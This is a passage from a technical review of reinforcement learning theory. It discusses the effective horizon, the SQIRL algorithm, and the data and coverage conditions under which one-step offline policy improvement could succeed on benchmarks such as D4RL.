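A large gap between the best action and the rest often reduces the data needed in online learning, but it is not enough to make offline learning efficient. Foster and colleagues write that their theorem "rules out gap-dependent regret bounds" in the offline setting, since the gap in their example is already constant. A gap can help only when combined with other conditions, as in the results of Liu and colleagues.

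### The effective horizon

The most successful attempt to predict practical difficulty comes from online learning. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) built complete tables of states and transitions for 155 deterministic environments, including shortened Atari games and small grid worlds. Surprisingly, in 104 of them, an agent can act optimally by always taking the action with the highest value under the Q-function of a random policy. PPO, a popular online method, found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

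The property suggests a simple algorithm. At each step in turn, the learner tries every sequence of k actions, finishes the episode with random play, and repeats this m times. It keeps the first action of the sequence with the best average return and moves on to the next step. With A actions and H steps per episode, this takes H²Aᵏm steps of interaction. Laidlaw and colleagues define the effective horizon as

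h = k + log_A m,

for the k and m that make this number smallest while still finding an optimal policy at least half the time. The cost is then H²Aʰ. This quantity is unrelated to 1/(1−γ), which has the same name.

h is about 50 if only one sequence of 50 actions earns any reward, but it is small if every correct action earns a reward, even if all the rewards arrive at the end of the episode. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, h is at most 10.2. That gives a bound of about 180 million steps, compared with roughly 10^25 in the worst case. PPO and DQN (a neural-network form of Q-learning) both needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

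Across the environments that PPO solved, the new bound based on h had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed and was typically off by a factor of 31. The worst-case bound had a correlation of 0.24 and was typically off by a factor of 72 billion. For comparison, the number of steps DQN needed had a correlation of 0.77 with PPO's.

*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to random transitions. Its algorithm, SQIRL, fits the returns of random play by regression and then runs k − 1 rounds of fitted Q-iteration. Each round may multiply the error by a factor α, so the required sample size grows like α^(2(k−1)). With α = 2, this factor is 256 for k = 5 and about 3 × 10²⁹ for k = 50. Errors can therefore multiply as they do in the lower bounds but still do little harm when k is small.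 In versions of the 155 environments with some randomness in the actions, SQIRL solved 85% of those that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve.

These results are strong evidence that worst-case bounds predict online difficulty poorly in benchmark games. They are less useful for predicting difficulty themselves, because computing h requires a full table of the environment and the researchers searched for the best k and m separately in each environment. Benchmark games may also be easier than average, since a benchmark on which every method fails is of little use to researchers.

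### What would have to hold offline

Both algorithms collect new episodes with the part of the policy they have already learned, which an offline learner can't do. Laidlaw and colleagues' example with frequent rewards shows the difference. Suppose there are two actions and 50 steps, each correct action earns a reward of 1, and nothing earns a reward after the first mistake. Under random play, the expected return is almost 2 after a correct first action and 0 after a wrong one. An online learner can try both actions once at each step and find the best policy in 100 episodes. A learner with only a log of random episodes faces the combination lock again, and would need about 2^49 episodes (6 × 10^14) to find the last correct action, unless the function class helped it to guess. If the log came instead from an expert who makes a mistake on 2% of steps, over a third of the episodes would reach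 the last step without a mistake.

A short effective horizon is therefore not enough without suitable data. With complete episodes and k = 1, the following conditions are sufficient. A single regression on observed returns estimates the behavior policy's Q-function, so that is the only function the class needs to contain. The action with the highest value under this function must be the best action, by a margin of at least Δ. The log must also cover the states that the learned policy reaches, with both the action it takes there and the best one. If C is the coverage constant and β is the root-mean-square error on the data, the learned policy makes a mistake at any given step with probability at most 4Cβ²/Δ². With C = 10, β = 0.02 and Δ = 0.5, this is at most 6.4%, or about three mistakes in 50 steps. Someone who only wants to improve on current practice can drop the requirement that the chosen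 action be the best, because acting greedily on the behavior policy's exact Q-function never lowers the return.

Some evidence suggests that real benchmarks come close to this. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) estimated the behavior policy's Q-function and improved the policy once, with a constraint to keep it near the data. On a large portion of D4RL, this beat the published results of methods that repeat the process. They suggest that the environments and behavior policies have a favorable structure, and attribute the other methods' weaker results to errors in evaluating new policies, which repeated optimization exploits. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the method as similar to their own with k = 1.

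More improvement steps sometimes help. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) divided the policy update in TD3+BC into up to four smaller steps, each of which keeps the new policy close to the previous one. When the total update was moderately large, the average score on nine D4RL tasks rose from 41.9 with one step to 79.9 with four. When the total update was small, the scores were similar, at 66.6 and 69.1. Part of the gain may come from the regression targets, which use the first and most cautious of the four policies. In another test, where the value estimates did not depend on the policy, extra steps helped on one dataset of mixed quality but ruined performance on two expert datasets where a single step had worked well.

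Neither study measured an effective horizon, and the steps that Choi and colleagues count are policy updates, not decisions in an episode. A direct test would use simulators with complete tables and logs from known policies. Researchers would compute the required lookahead, the gap and the coverage for each log, then check whether these quantities predict which offline methods succeed without tuning that requires running the policies. A hospital would still have to estimate the same quantities without a table of its patients' possible states.
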